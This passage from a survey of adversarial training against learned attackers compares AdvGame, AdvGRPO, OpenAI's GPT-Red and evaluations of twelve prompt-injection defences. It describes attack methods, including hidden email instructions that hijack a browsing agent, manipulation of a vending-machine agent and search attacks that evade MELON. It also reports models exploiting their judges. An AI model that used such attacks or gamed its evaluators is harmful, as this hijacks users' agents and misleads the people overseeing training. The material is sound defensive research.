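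Training against a fixed attacker achieved 53 of the full method's 61-percentage-point reduction in failures, leaving a failure rate of 16.6%. Letting the attacker adapt to the defender roughly halved that rate, to 8.5%. The judge and the running average both mattered more than the attacker's adaptivity.

Scoring replies one at a time led to higher training rewards but worse benchmark results, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit the judge. Training rewards were also higher with a 7-billion-parameter judge than with a 32-billion-parameter one, which Paulus and colleagues interpret as another sign of exploitation.

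Training also made the defender more resistant to attacks aimed directly at it. On HarmBench, PAIR's success rate was 45.0% against the original Qwen2.5-7B, 37.2% against Self-RedTeam's version and 7.2% against AdvGame's. For GCG, whose strings are meaningless to a reader, the rates were 61.6%, 23.4% and 25.3%. That AdvGame did not outperform Self-RedTeam on GCG fits its design, since the drift penalty keeps its attacker writing ordinary language.

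AdvGame's attacker is useful on its own. It could try ten prompts per HarmBench request, and an attack counted as successful if any of them worked. It succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original model, more than PAIR did, and on 11.3% against the defender it had trained with.

The paper also compares AdvGame with LAT, though from slightly different starting models: AdvGame trained Llama 3.1 8B, and the released LAT model was a Llama 3 8B. The two were almost equally robust, with attack success rates of 6.4% for AdvGame and 5.8% for LAT on WildJailbreak, and 7.4% and 7.0% on HarmBench's jailbreaks. AdvGame's model answered 88.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 62.0% for LAT's. However, DAN prompts succeeded 42.0% of the time against AdvGame and never against LAT. AdvGame barely improved on the original Llama's rate of 49.3%, probably because its attacker seldom wrote such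 prompts.

### AdvGRPO's rewards

AdvGRPO trains both models with GRPO, the method behind RL-Hammer and PISmith. The group it compares consists of eight separate rounds between attacker and defender on the same request. Unlike the pass-or-fail rewards of many prompt-injection attackers, AdvGRPO's rewards are graded. GPT-4.1 scores each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it serves the harmful request (a), how harmful it is (h) and how detailed it is (d), and the attack reward is

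$$r_{\text{attack}}=\frac{a\,(h+d)}{200}$$

Because the reward is multiplied by *a*, an off-topic reply earns the attacker nothing. A relevant, detailed but completely harmless reply could still earn the attacker 0.5, so this reward may push the defender towards saying less, whereas AdvGame's reward is higher for a helpful deflection than for a flat refusal.

The attacker is also rewarded for writing a coherent prompt that follows the request and the assigned strategy. This helps early in training, when few attacks succeed and the attack reward provides little training signal. The defender receives 1 − r_attack on harmful requests and a score for relevance and detail on harmless ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues also added a rule that cancels the defender's reward when the defender answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because such answers could fool the judge.

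Like PIPETTE, AdvGRPO standardises each reward before adding them up. Suppose that the attack reward has a standard deviation of 0.30 within a group and the prompt reward one of 0.03, and that the prompt reward has half the weight. If AdvGRPO added the two first, the prompt reward's contribution would vary only a twentieth as much. Instead, it normalises each reward k within the group and then applies the weights w_k:

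$$z_k=\frac{r_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon},\qquad A=\text{norm}_{\text{batch}}\Big(\sum_k w_k z_k\Big)$$

The prompt reward in the example now varies half as much as the attack reward, in line with its weight. Separate normalisation should matter mainly for the attacker, because each of the defender's groups contains only one kind of reward.

### Why the defender wins too easily from scratch

The attacker and defender take turns training, each for ten steps while the other is frozen. If both start untrained, the defender soon dominates. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones.

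GRPO makes the imbalance worse because the models learn only from differences in reward within a group. In a simplified case where each attack either succeeds or fails, a 1% success rate means that all eight rounds fail in 92% of groups, and neither model learns from those requests. At a 50% success rate, all eight rounds end the same way in fewer than 1% of groups. A defender that gets ahead early can therefore stop improving after learning to resist only weak attacks.

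AdvGRPO first trains the attacker alone for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1. This raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker's success rate on HarmBench from 33.0% to 79.5% with a single prompt per request. Without this attacker training, a version of the same Qwen model with its safety training removed succeeded only 25.5% of the time, below the ordinary model's 33.0%. The trained attacker reached 91.0% with up to five turns of conversation, but the reported defenders all trained against single prompts.

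The next table shows what happened when Bullwinkel and colleagues removed each component. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations. The first three columns are attack success rates, and the last is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGRPO | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 95.6 ± 1.8 |
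| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 96.8 ± 2.1 |
| Models switch every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 96.3 ± 1.0 |
| No head start for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |

The full method had the lowest average success rate on all three attack tests, but three runs are too few to measure the differences well. On WildJailbreak, removing the head start raised the success rate by 10.3 points, with a standard error of about 10. The head start and separate normalisation may have their clearest effect on consistency, since some runs without one or the other must have gone much worse than others.

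### Comparing the methods on Qwen2.5-7B

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, and AdvGRPO with Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. WildJailbreak attacks succeed 85.9% of the time against the original model, 41.1% against Self-RedTeam, 8.5% against AdvGame, and 31.7% or 21.2% against AdvGRPO trained with a 7B or 14B attacker. The original model answers 95.6% of XSTest prompts, Self-RedTeam 82.8%, AdvGame 81.2%, and AdvGRPO 95.6% with the 7B attacker or 93.6% with the 14B. AdvGame appears to be the most robust, and AdvGRPO far less prone to over-refusal than the other two.

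But the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures come from the AdvGame paper, where the same original model scored quite differently. The table below groups the results by who ran the tests. The fourth column gives the percentage by which each method cut the original model's success rate.

| Tests from | Model | WildJailbreak ASR | Reduction | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame paper | Original | 69.6 | – | 82.4 |
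| AdvGame paper | Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 41% | 82.8 |
| AdvGame paper | AdvGame | 8.5 | 88% | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO paper | Original | 85.9 | – | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO paper | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7 | 63% | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO paper | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2 | 75% | 93.6 |
| Self-RedTeam paper | Original | 86.4 | – | 94.8 |
| Self-RedTeam paper | Self-RedTeam | 48.9 | 43% | 96.0 |

The apparent gap in over-refusal mostly disappears when we compare each model with its starting point. AdvGame lowered XSTest compliance by 1.2 points, and AdvGRPO lowered it by 0 or 2 points. AdvGame still leads in robustness when we compare reductions instead of raw rates.

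The most likely reason the figures differ is the judge. Paulus and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether responses were harmful, rather than whether the model refused. The other two groups used the Allen Institute for AI's safety tests with the tests' usual classifiers, and got nearly the same scores for the original model. The prompt format may also have mattered, because Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam with instructions to reason before answering. They found that Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of DAN prompts from 39.0% to 22.2%, whereas Paulus and colleagues measured 36.3% both before and after. A stricter or more lenient judge would not easily produce that pattern by itself.

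The HarmBench comparison is also doubtful. AdvGame and AdvGRPO with the larger attacker both score 4.7%, but the original model scored 31.6% in AdvGame's test and 18.8% in AdvGRPO's. The 18.8% is closer to Liu and colleagues' result for HarmBench's plain requests (16.3%) than for its jailbreaks (27.8%), so the two tests may have used different prompts.

AdvGame also had the advantage of taking its seeds from WildJailbreak, the source of the test on which it did best, while AdvGRPO took its harmful requests from a different dataset, AdvBench. Paulus and colleagues allowed each AdvGame run up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, while Self-RedTeam's runs took 8 to 16 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU. Some of AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam could therefore come from longer training rather than from its separate models and rewards.

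### Stronger attackers and over-refusal

Increasing AdvGRPO's attacker from 7 to 14 billion parameters cut the attack success rate from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. The results without the attacker's head start also support this conclusion, but the size comparison uses one training run per attacker size.

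The more robust defender also refused more often, answering 88.8% of WildJailbreak's suspicious-looking but harmless prompts, down from 95.6% when trained against the smaller attacker. This may be because AdvGRPO's attacker disguises only harmful requests, while the defender sees harmless ones undisguised. As the attacker improves, elaborate wording becomes a better sign of harm, and the defender has few disguised harmless prompts from which to learn otherwise.

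AdvGame's attacker also rewrites harmless requests, but the defender benefits only if the attacker does this well. After AdvGame training, the share of the same harmless prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B's share fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker Llama attacker, which they think produced too few difficult harmless prompts. They suggest adding ready-made ones to the training data.

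### The same few stories

AdvGRPO's attacker had a high success rate but suffered from strategy collapse, coming to present almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that training against such a narrow range of attacks left the defender weak against DAN prompts, which still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

They tried two remedies based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the attacker's token choices are. An entropy bonus, adapted from PISmith, rewards less predictable choices in the first five tokens, where the attacker usually commits to a framing. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), estimates which tokens' updates would raise entropy and which would lower it, then rescales them so the two effects cancel. The table compares three 14B attackers after 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1, with eight attacks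 per request. Lower word overlap and greater embedding distance mean more variety.

| Remedy | Token entropy | ASR | Word overlap | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 1.60 | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 1.17 | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

With the bonus, the attacker varied its framing a little, using documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but the success rate fell by ten points. Raising the bonus's maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker incoherent. With OPEFO, there was little imbalance to correct, and the attacker kept using novels.

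Like RL-Hammer's rewards for varied wording, entropy can rise without any new strategy. If each prompt x uses one strategy k, the entropy of the prompts splits into two parts:

$$H(x)=H(k)+H(x\mid k)$$

For one plot told in 1,000 equally likely ways, H(k) is zero but H(x) is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats (the table's unit). Bullwinkel and colleagues instead recommend a reward for new strategies, which is close to what PIPETTE provides. They tested the remedies only against a frozen target, so entropy control might help more against a defender that learns to resist the plot the attacker uses most.

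### Is group-relative training stable?

Paulus and colleagues also trained a version of AdvGame with GRPO. Its rewards fluctuated widely and the defender's performance on validation prompts declined, while DPO's curves stayed smooth. On Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time with GRPO and 8.5% with DPO. On Llama, GRPO lowered the rate to 1.5%, but the model answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The researchers do not claim that these results hold for GRPO in general, and they suggest that better settings or rewards might help.

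Bullwinkel and colleagues report that GRPO was stable in every run, even after they removed separate normalisation, the ten-step turns or the attacker's head start, so none of these can explain the stability. It might instead come from the stronger judge, the graded rewards or training small add-on adapters instead of the full model. But their evidence for stability is that the defender stayed helpful on harmless prompts. Its safety varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 17 points on WildJailbreak.

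The two groups' results are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Compared with the original model, GRPO cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by 68% in AdvGame's experiment and by 63% or 75% in AdvGRPO's. Both show that GRPO can produce a much more robust defender.

It is harder to tell whether DPO is better, because AdvGame's main comparison also changed the judge and the source of the training text. DPO used a judge that compared pairs of replies and text from a lagging running average of the model, while GRPO used a judge that scored single replies and text from the current model. Without paired comparisons, DPO's attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8%, and without the running average it rose to 49.5%, both worse than GRPO's 22.3%. GRPO did much worse with the running average, at 55.6%. DPO's advantage in these experiments thus depends on its ability to learn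 from the running average's text and on a judge that compares replies instead of scoring them.

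## A learned attacker in production training: GPT-Red

In the experiments so far, researchers retrained only open models against learned attackers. OpenAI has used the same approach on its products. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a learned attacker that targets the agent in Atlas, a web browser where the agent reads pages, clicks and types for the user.

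OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train this attacker to write instructions that could be hidden in a web page or an email. Before settling on an injection, the attacker could test a draft in a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hoped its own attacker would find weaknesses before they did. In one published case, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

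OpenAI trained new versions of the agent on these attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and released one version to all Atlas users. This shows that a company can run such a loop on a live product, but OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the training, so it is unclear how much the agent improved. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

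### What GPT-Red can see and change

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends the approach to most of the work GPT models do. OpenAI took tasks it already used to train ordinary skills, such as browsing, reading email, calling software functions and writing code, and gave the attacker a place to interfere in each. OpenAI can convert new kinds of task in the same way, so coverage can grow with the models' abilities, though it is limited to the kinds of task OpenAI has thought to include.

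The training covers two kinds of prompt injection. In an indirect injection, GPT-Red can alter either one tool response, such as a search result, or a small set of files. It cannot alter files that carry special authority, such as a user's standing instructions for a coding agent. The attack goals include extracting simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting directories. In a direct injection, GPT-Red writes a chat message that tries to override a higher-priority instruction, such as a developer's order never to reveal a PIN.

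These limits correspond to Δ in a perturbation search, but they mostly determine where the adversarial text goes. GPT-Red can write almost anything there, within some restrictions on length and format.

### Searching before submitting

GPT-Red has a terminal and a tool for querying the defender. It writes a draft attack to a file and passes the file path to the tool, which inserts the draft at the chosen point and runs the defender. The tool can return the defender's actions and token probabilities, along with comments from judge models. GPT-Red then edits the file and tries again. Because it can also write code, it can test many versions at once. In one published example, it tried five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four.

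To test whether this kind of search helps, OpenAI compared an untrained attacker using the tool with the same attacker making independent attempts. The score was the percentage of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. For the same number of defender queries, the attacker that could learn from earlier replies scored higher, and its lead grew with the number of queries. Training added to the benefit, as GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries and tended to make more queries.

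OpenAI calls this black-box access because GPT-Red never sees the defender's parameters. But an outsider attacking a finished product would often lack the token probabilities and the full record of the defender's actions, so GPT-Red's success rates may be higher than those of a similar attacker without that access.

### The self-play loop

Each round of training has seven steps.

1. OpenAI's system samples a task, with a conversation, a set of files and one defender.
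2. It selects the point where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, along with any information the threat model allows.
3. The attacker queries the defender as often as its budget permits and submits a final attack. The system discards the trial runs.
4. The system checks that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
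6. It calculates a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender runs again in step 5, so an attack that worked in one of five trials has only about a 20% chance of earning the reward. This pushes the attacker towards reliable attacks.

For indirect injections, the attacker's and defender's rewards in step 6 are not exact opposites. The attacker has to achieve its goal, while the defender has to both ignore the injection and finish the user's task. If the defender stops halfway, neither earns a reward. AdvGame's rewards are similar in that its attacker gains little by confusing the defender.

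Programs and language models carry out the checks in step 4. They can reject an attack that is too long or does not match the format of a real tool response. For jailbreaks, they also reject prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a translation, because the reply would give the user nothing new. OpenAI inspected the results and considered the checks highly effective.

But they do not catch everything. In one of OpenAI's examples, the defender was told not to use pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program treated as a violation. OpenAI says such tricks are common. They correspond to wrong labels in word substitution, because a defender that trains on them learns to avoid harmless replies.

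OpenAI studied the loop in smaller runs on direct injections, with a GPT-5-series model as the defender. The attack success rate fell as the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. The attacker started with simple attempts to override instructions and later used more elaborate attacks. Late versions of the attacker were better than early ones at breaking almost every version of the defender, old or new, so learning to exploit new weaknesses had not made the attacker worse at exploiting old ones.

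### A population of defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, the collapse that also affected AdvGRPO and RL-Hammer. OpenAI's remedy was to train one attacker against many defenders. In the notation of the earlier sections, its objective is roughly

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{e,k}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid e,\theta_k),\;y\sim p_{\theta_k}(\cdot\mid e,x)}\big[v(x)\,s(e,y)\big]$$

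Here e is the task, k is the defender chosen for the round, v is 1 for a valid attack and 0 otherwise, and s is the reward for success. The attacker's output depends on θ_k only through its queries to that defender.

Suppose there are nine defenders, each with a different weakness. A general-purpose strategy works 40% of the time against each of them. A specialised strategy works 80% of the time against the defender with the matching weakness and 10% of the time against the other eight, so an attacker that always uses the same specialised strategy succeeds about 18% of the time on average. An attacker that first identifies the defender's weakness and then uses the matching strategy succeeds 80% of the time. If there were only one defender, an attacker could reach 80% by memorising one strategy.

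The remedy works only if the defenders have different weaknesses. If the general strategy worked 90% of the time on all nine defenders, the attacker could again rely on it alone. OpenAI found it especially useful to include defenders that were highly robust to different types of attack.

In an early run, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders. This is weaker evidence that its strategies varied, because wording alone can make an attack fail on another model. Counting the strategies, as Liu and colleagues did for Self-RedTeam, would test for variety more directly.

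For the final run, OpenAI used its past models up to GPT-5.5 as defenders and started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The run took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI calls it the largest published safety run of its kind. OpenAI doesn't report the GPU-hours, but the total must be far above AdvGame's.

### GPT-Red as an attacker

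OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of a 2025 public competition in which people wrote indirect prompt injections for fixed scenarios. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

Much of this gap comes from the search tool. GPT-5.5, which had no training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it had to write an injection without querying the target, and did much better when it could query it. GPT-Red did better still. Its lead over GPT-5.5 with the same tool is the best measure of what training added. GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target, since OpenAI had not trained it on attacks from strong automated red-teamers. OpenAI cautions that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because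 people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

Two smaller tests used whole systems. In the first, GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It met all three of its goals on the real machine by getting the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order. In the second, attackers attempted ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, with three runs per attacker. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones.

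### Does a trained attacker make a better teacher?

OpenAI also compared defenders that were each trained against one of three attackers: a frozen language model instructed to attack, a frozen model that could also query the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. On held-out direct injections, the defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

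This comparison is useful because it separates search from learning, and search alone did not match self-play. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the two models adapting to each other. To measure that, OpenAI would also need to train an attacker against a frozen defender and then train a defender on its attacks. OpenAI did try training only the attacker, which did worse against defenders it had not trained against and was more prone to collapse, but OpenAI did not report how well a defender learned from such an attacker.

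The choice of test may also have favoured self-play. Most of OpenAI's direct-injection benchmarks contain attacks from earlier trained attackers. Self-play also uses a trained attacker, so the benchmark attacks were probably more similar to the self-play defender's training data than to the other defenders'.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. GPT-Red had finished training before it generated injections for GPT-5.6, so its parameters did not change in response to the new model, whereas they had changed in response to the defenders in the self-play run. For GPT-5.6, this was closer to training on a collection of attacks, except that the attacker that generated them had practised on many models. OpenAI plans to adapt between releases by training new attackers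 against more robust models.

On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI doesn't name that model or give either failure rate, so the drop could have been from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. It does give an absolute rate for GPT-Red's own direct injections, where Sol failed on 0.05% of attempts, or one in 2,000. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

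Indirect injections worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, so Sol, the flagship, was slightly easier to hijack than the cheaper models. OpenAI measured these rates per attempt and without its products' other safeguards, and they do not estimate how often real attacks succeed.

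One of GPT-Red's predecessors discovered a class of attack that imitates the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treats an outsider's instructions as its own conclusions. In OpenAI's benchmark, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

GPT-Red's share of this progress is hard to determine because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and OpenAI did not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI began using GPT-Red's predecessors in training with GPT-5.2 according to its paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to its announcement. GPT-5.1 is a reasonable baseline because it came before both, but a comparison that starts with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 may understate the attackers' contribution.

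### The training attacker and other attackers

A low failure rate against GPT-Red shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist the attacker it trained against. OpenAI's held-out tests only partly establish whether it resists other attackers. The table groups these tests by who wrote the attacks.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Writer of the attacks | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
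| Copy of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red, able to query the target | under 4% |
| Strongest attacks, new datasets and coding tasks | Automated attackers | 11% to just under 50% |
| Replay of attacks from the 2025 competition | People | 0% |

The third row is the hardest test. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each main type of task and excluded coding agents from the training. Robustness rose during training in all of these held-out tests, although GPT-5.6 had seen none of the attacks, so it had learned more than how to resist the specific attacks it was trained on. But it still failed far more often than the 0.05% figure suggests. Some of the recorded failures come from ambiguous tasks and scoring errors, which OpenAI says can keep any model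 from a perfect score.

The only recorded success in the last row was a grading mistake. The attackers in that row really were different, but their attacks were static and dated from 2025. Replaying old attacks can be misleading, as Yoo and Qi found when they generated new TextFooler attacks against their retrained classifier. No test in OpenAI's paper used a different attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6.

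### Checks on capability and over-refusal

Training on indirect injections discourages over-refusal, because the defender has to finish the user's task to earn its reward. OpenAI also mixed these tasks with GPT-5.6's ordinary training.

OpenAI reports that it tested general capabilities, found normal capabilities unaffected, and designed its own tasks to detect over-refusal. It concludes that the model became better at resisting malicious instructions instead of refusing legitimate requests by default. That is plausible given the rewards, but neither the paper nor the announcement gives figures for these checks. Readers therefore cannot compare any loss of capability or increase in over-refusal with the XSTest results for DAT or AdvGame, or with the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed after PIPETTE's training.

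### GPT-6 and later models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes further adversarial training with an automated red-teaming agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company used its latest internal attackers to test Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. In the GPT-Red tests, robustness to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and robustness to direct injections reached 99.99%. OpenAI also retired two older injection benchmarks because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

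An external test found a smaller gain than OpenAI's own test did. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran 1,810 selected indirect injections from its 2026 competitions. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed as 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, these figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a 3.5-fold drop. In OpenAI's test, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold drop.

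The conversion is rough, because some scenarios are surely easier than others. The version of Astra that Gray Swan tested also had safeguards enabled, which may have improved its results. Even so, one would expect this difference if some of Astra's gain were specific to GPT-Red and the rest carried over to other attacks.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in its jailbreak tests. An attacker that had supplied no training data wrote half of the prompts in each fixed set, and Astra refused a high proportion of all the prompts. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that worked over several turns. According to OpenAI, these attackers differed considerably from those in training. These tests measure generalisation better than replaying old human attacks does, although OpenAI developed and ran them.

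The smaller GPT-6 models improved less. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) when it released the two models to ChatGPT users in October. The journalist 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives their robustness to indirect injections as 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna, which means failure rates of 2.87% and 4.20%. In the GPT-5.6 generation, the failure rates were 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna. If OpenAI kept the test the same, the cheapest model became easier to hijack despite further training of this kind.

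OpenAI also reports that its models sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection, a possible side effect of the training. It treats this mainly as a problem for interpreting its tests, but an agent that made the same mistake in real use might ignore a genuine warning. An ordinary over-refusal test would not detect this mistake.

Resistance to jailbreaks can also decline between releases. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relayed OpenAI's statement that it had seen such regressions in both models and had adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and OpenAI had said in July that it planned to broaden the attacker's training on jailbreaks.

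## Tests against attacks absent from training

A model that has trained on an attack usually resists it, but it may have learned only to recognise that attack's form. R2D2 almost completely resisted GCG, the attack it trained on. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion attacked R2D2 with a prompt template and a random search for extra tokens that made its reply more likely to open agreeably. GPT-4 judged the attack successful on every request. The same doubt applies to DAT and GPT-5.6. DAT's advantage came mostly from a test with its own sampling method, and OpenAI did not test GPT-5.6 against a different attacker that could adapt to it.

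### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers use "adaptive" both for attacks designed around a specific defence and for attacks that the attacker revises after each reply from the live model.

Work on image classifiers mostly used "adaptive" for attacks designed to beat a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have beaten every defence they studied, and that tuning an attack to a defence could not be automated.

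Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested a language-model attacker that sees how an agent replied in earlier rounds and revises its approach, while the agent treats each round as a new interaction. When they scored only the attacker's first turn, the attack success rate was 0–1%, so nearly every success came from a later turn. But more turns also give the attacker more attempts, so this result does not isolate the value of revision the way OpenAI's comparison with independent attempts did.

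An attack can be adaptive in only one of these senses. The searches against PIPETTE, for example, revised their injections without any information about its checks.

Attacks on MELON, a defence for agents, succeeded more often when they used details of its design. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise the retrieved data. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from an injection. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama 3.3 70B with a search that revised its injections query by query, and succeeded 76% of the time. When they also gave the search full details of MELON's design, it found injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

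### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, including MELON. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Of the defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on attacks. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, while Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor add a separate filter. MELON and Data Sentinel rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

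For each defence, the researchers chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work. One was an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which read a description of the defence and revised each attack over five rounds. Another was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising injections, with up to 800 queries per case.

All three defences based on training failed. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. RPO, which optimises a protective prompt against known attacks, failed 98% of the time.

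The table shows results for prompt injection on 80 AgentDojo cases. The static attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The median number of queries covers only the cases in which the search succeeded.

| Model and defence | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 35% | 100% | 14 | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73.2% |
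| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 57.7% |
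| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72.2% |

Meta-SecAlign's training lowered the static ASR by 30 points but the search attack's ASR by only four. It also raised the median number of queries the search needed from 14 to 37, which is still very few. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the search better than any other system except the one with PIGuard, which suggests that the choice of base model can matter more than the defence.

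Nasr and colleagues argue from the history of image classifiers that training on examples produced in advance, or by weak attacks, doesn't generalise. In their view, adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when it optimises attacks inside the training loop, and even then only against the kinds of attack it optimises.

Data Sentinel fine-tunes a detector with a min-max objective, but the reinforcement-learning attacker still got past it, which suggests that such an objective is not enough by itself. But none of the 12 defences trained a model alongside a learned attacker, as Self-RedTeam and AdvGame do, so the study does not show how well such models would resist attack. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had also bypassed all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates above 50%.

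People were the most successful attackers. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people because it compares one run of the search with the combined attempts of everyone who tried a scenario. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

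Some participants defeated the Prompt Sandwiching defence on GPT-5 Mini, although only 0.2–0.3% of submissions against it succeeded.

### Model size and compute

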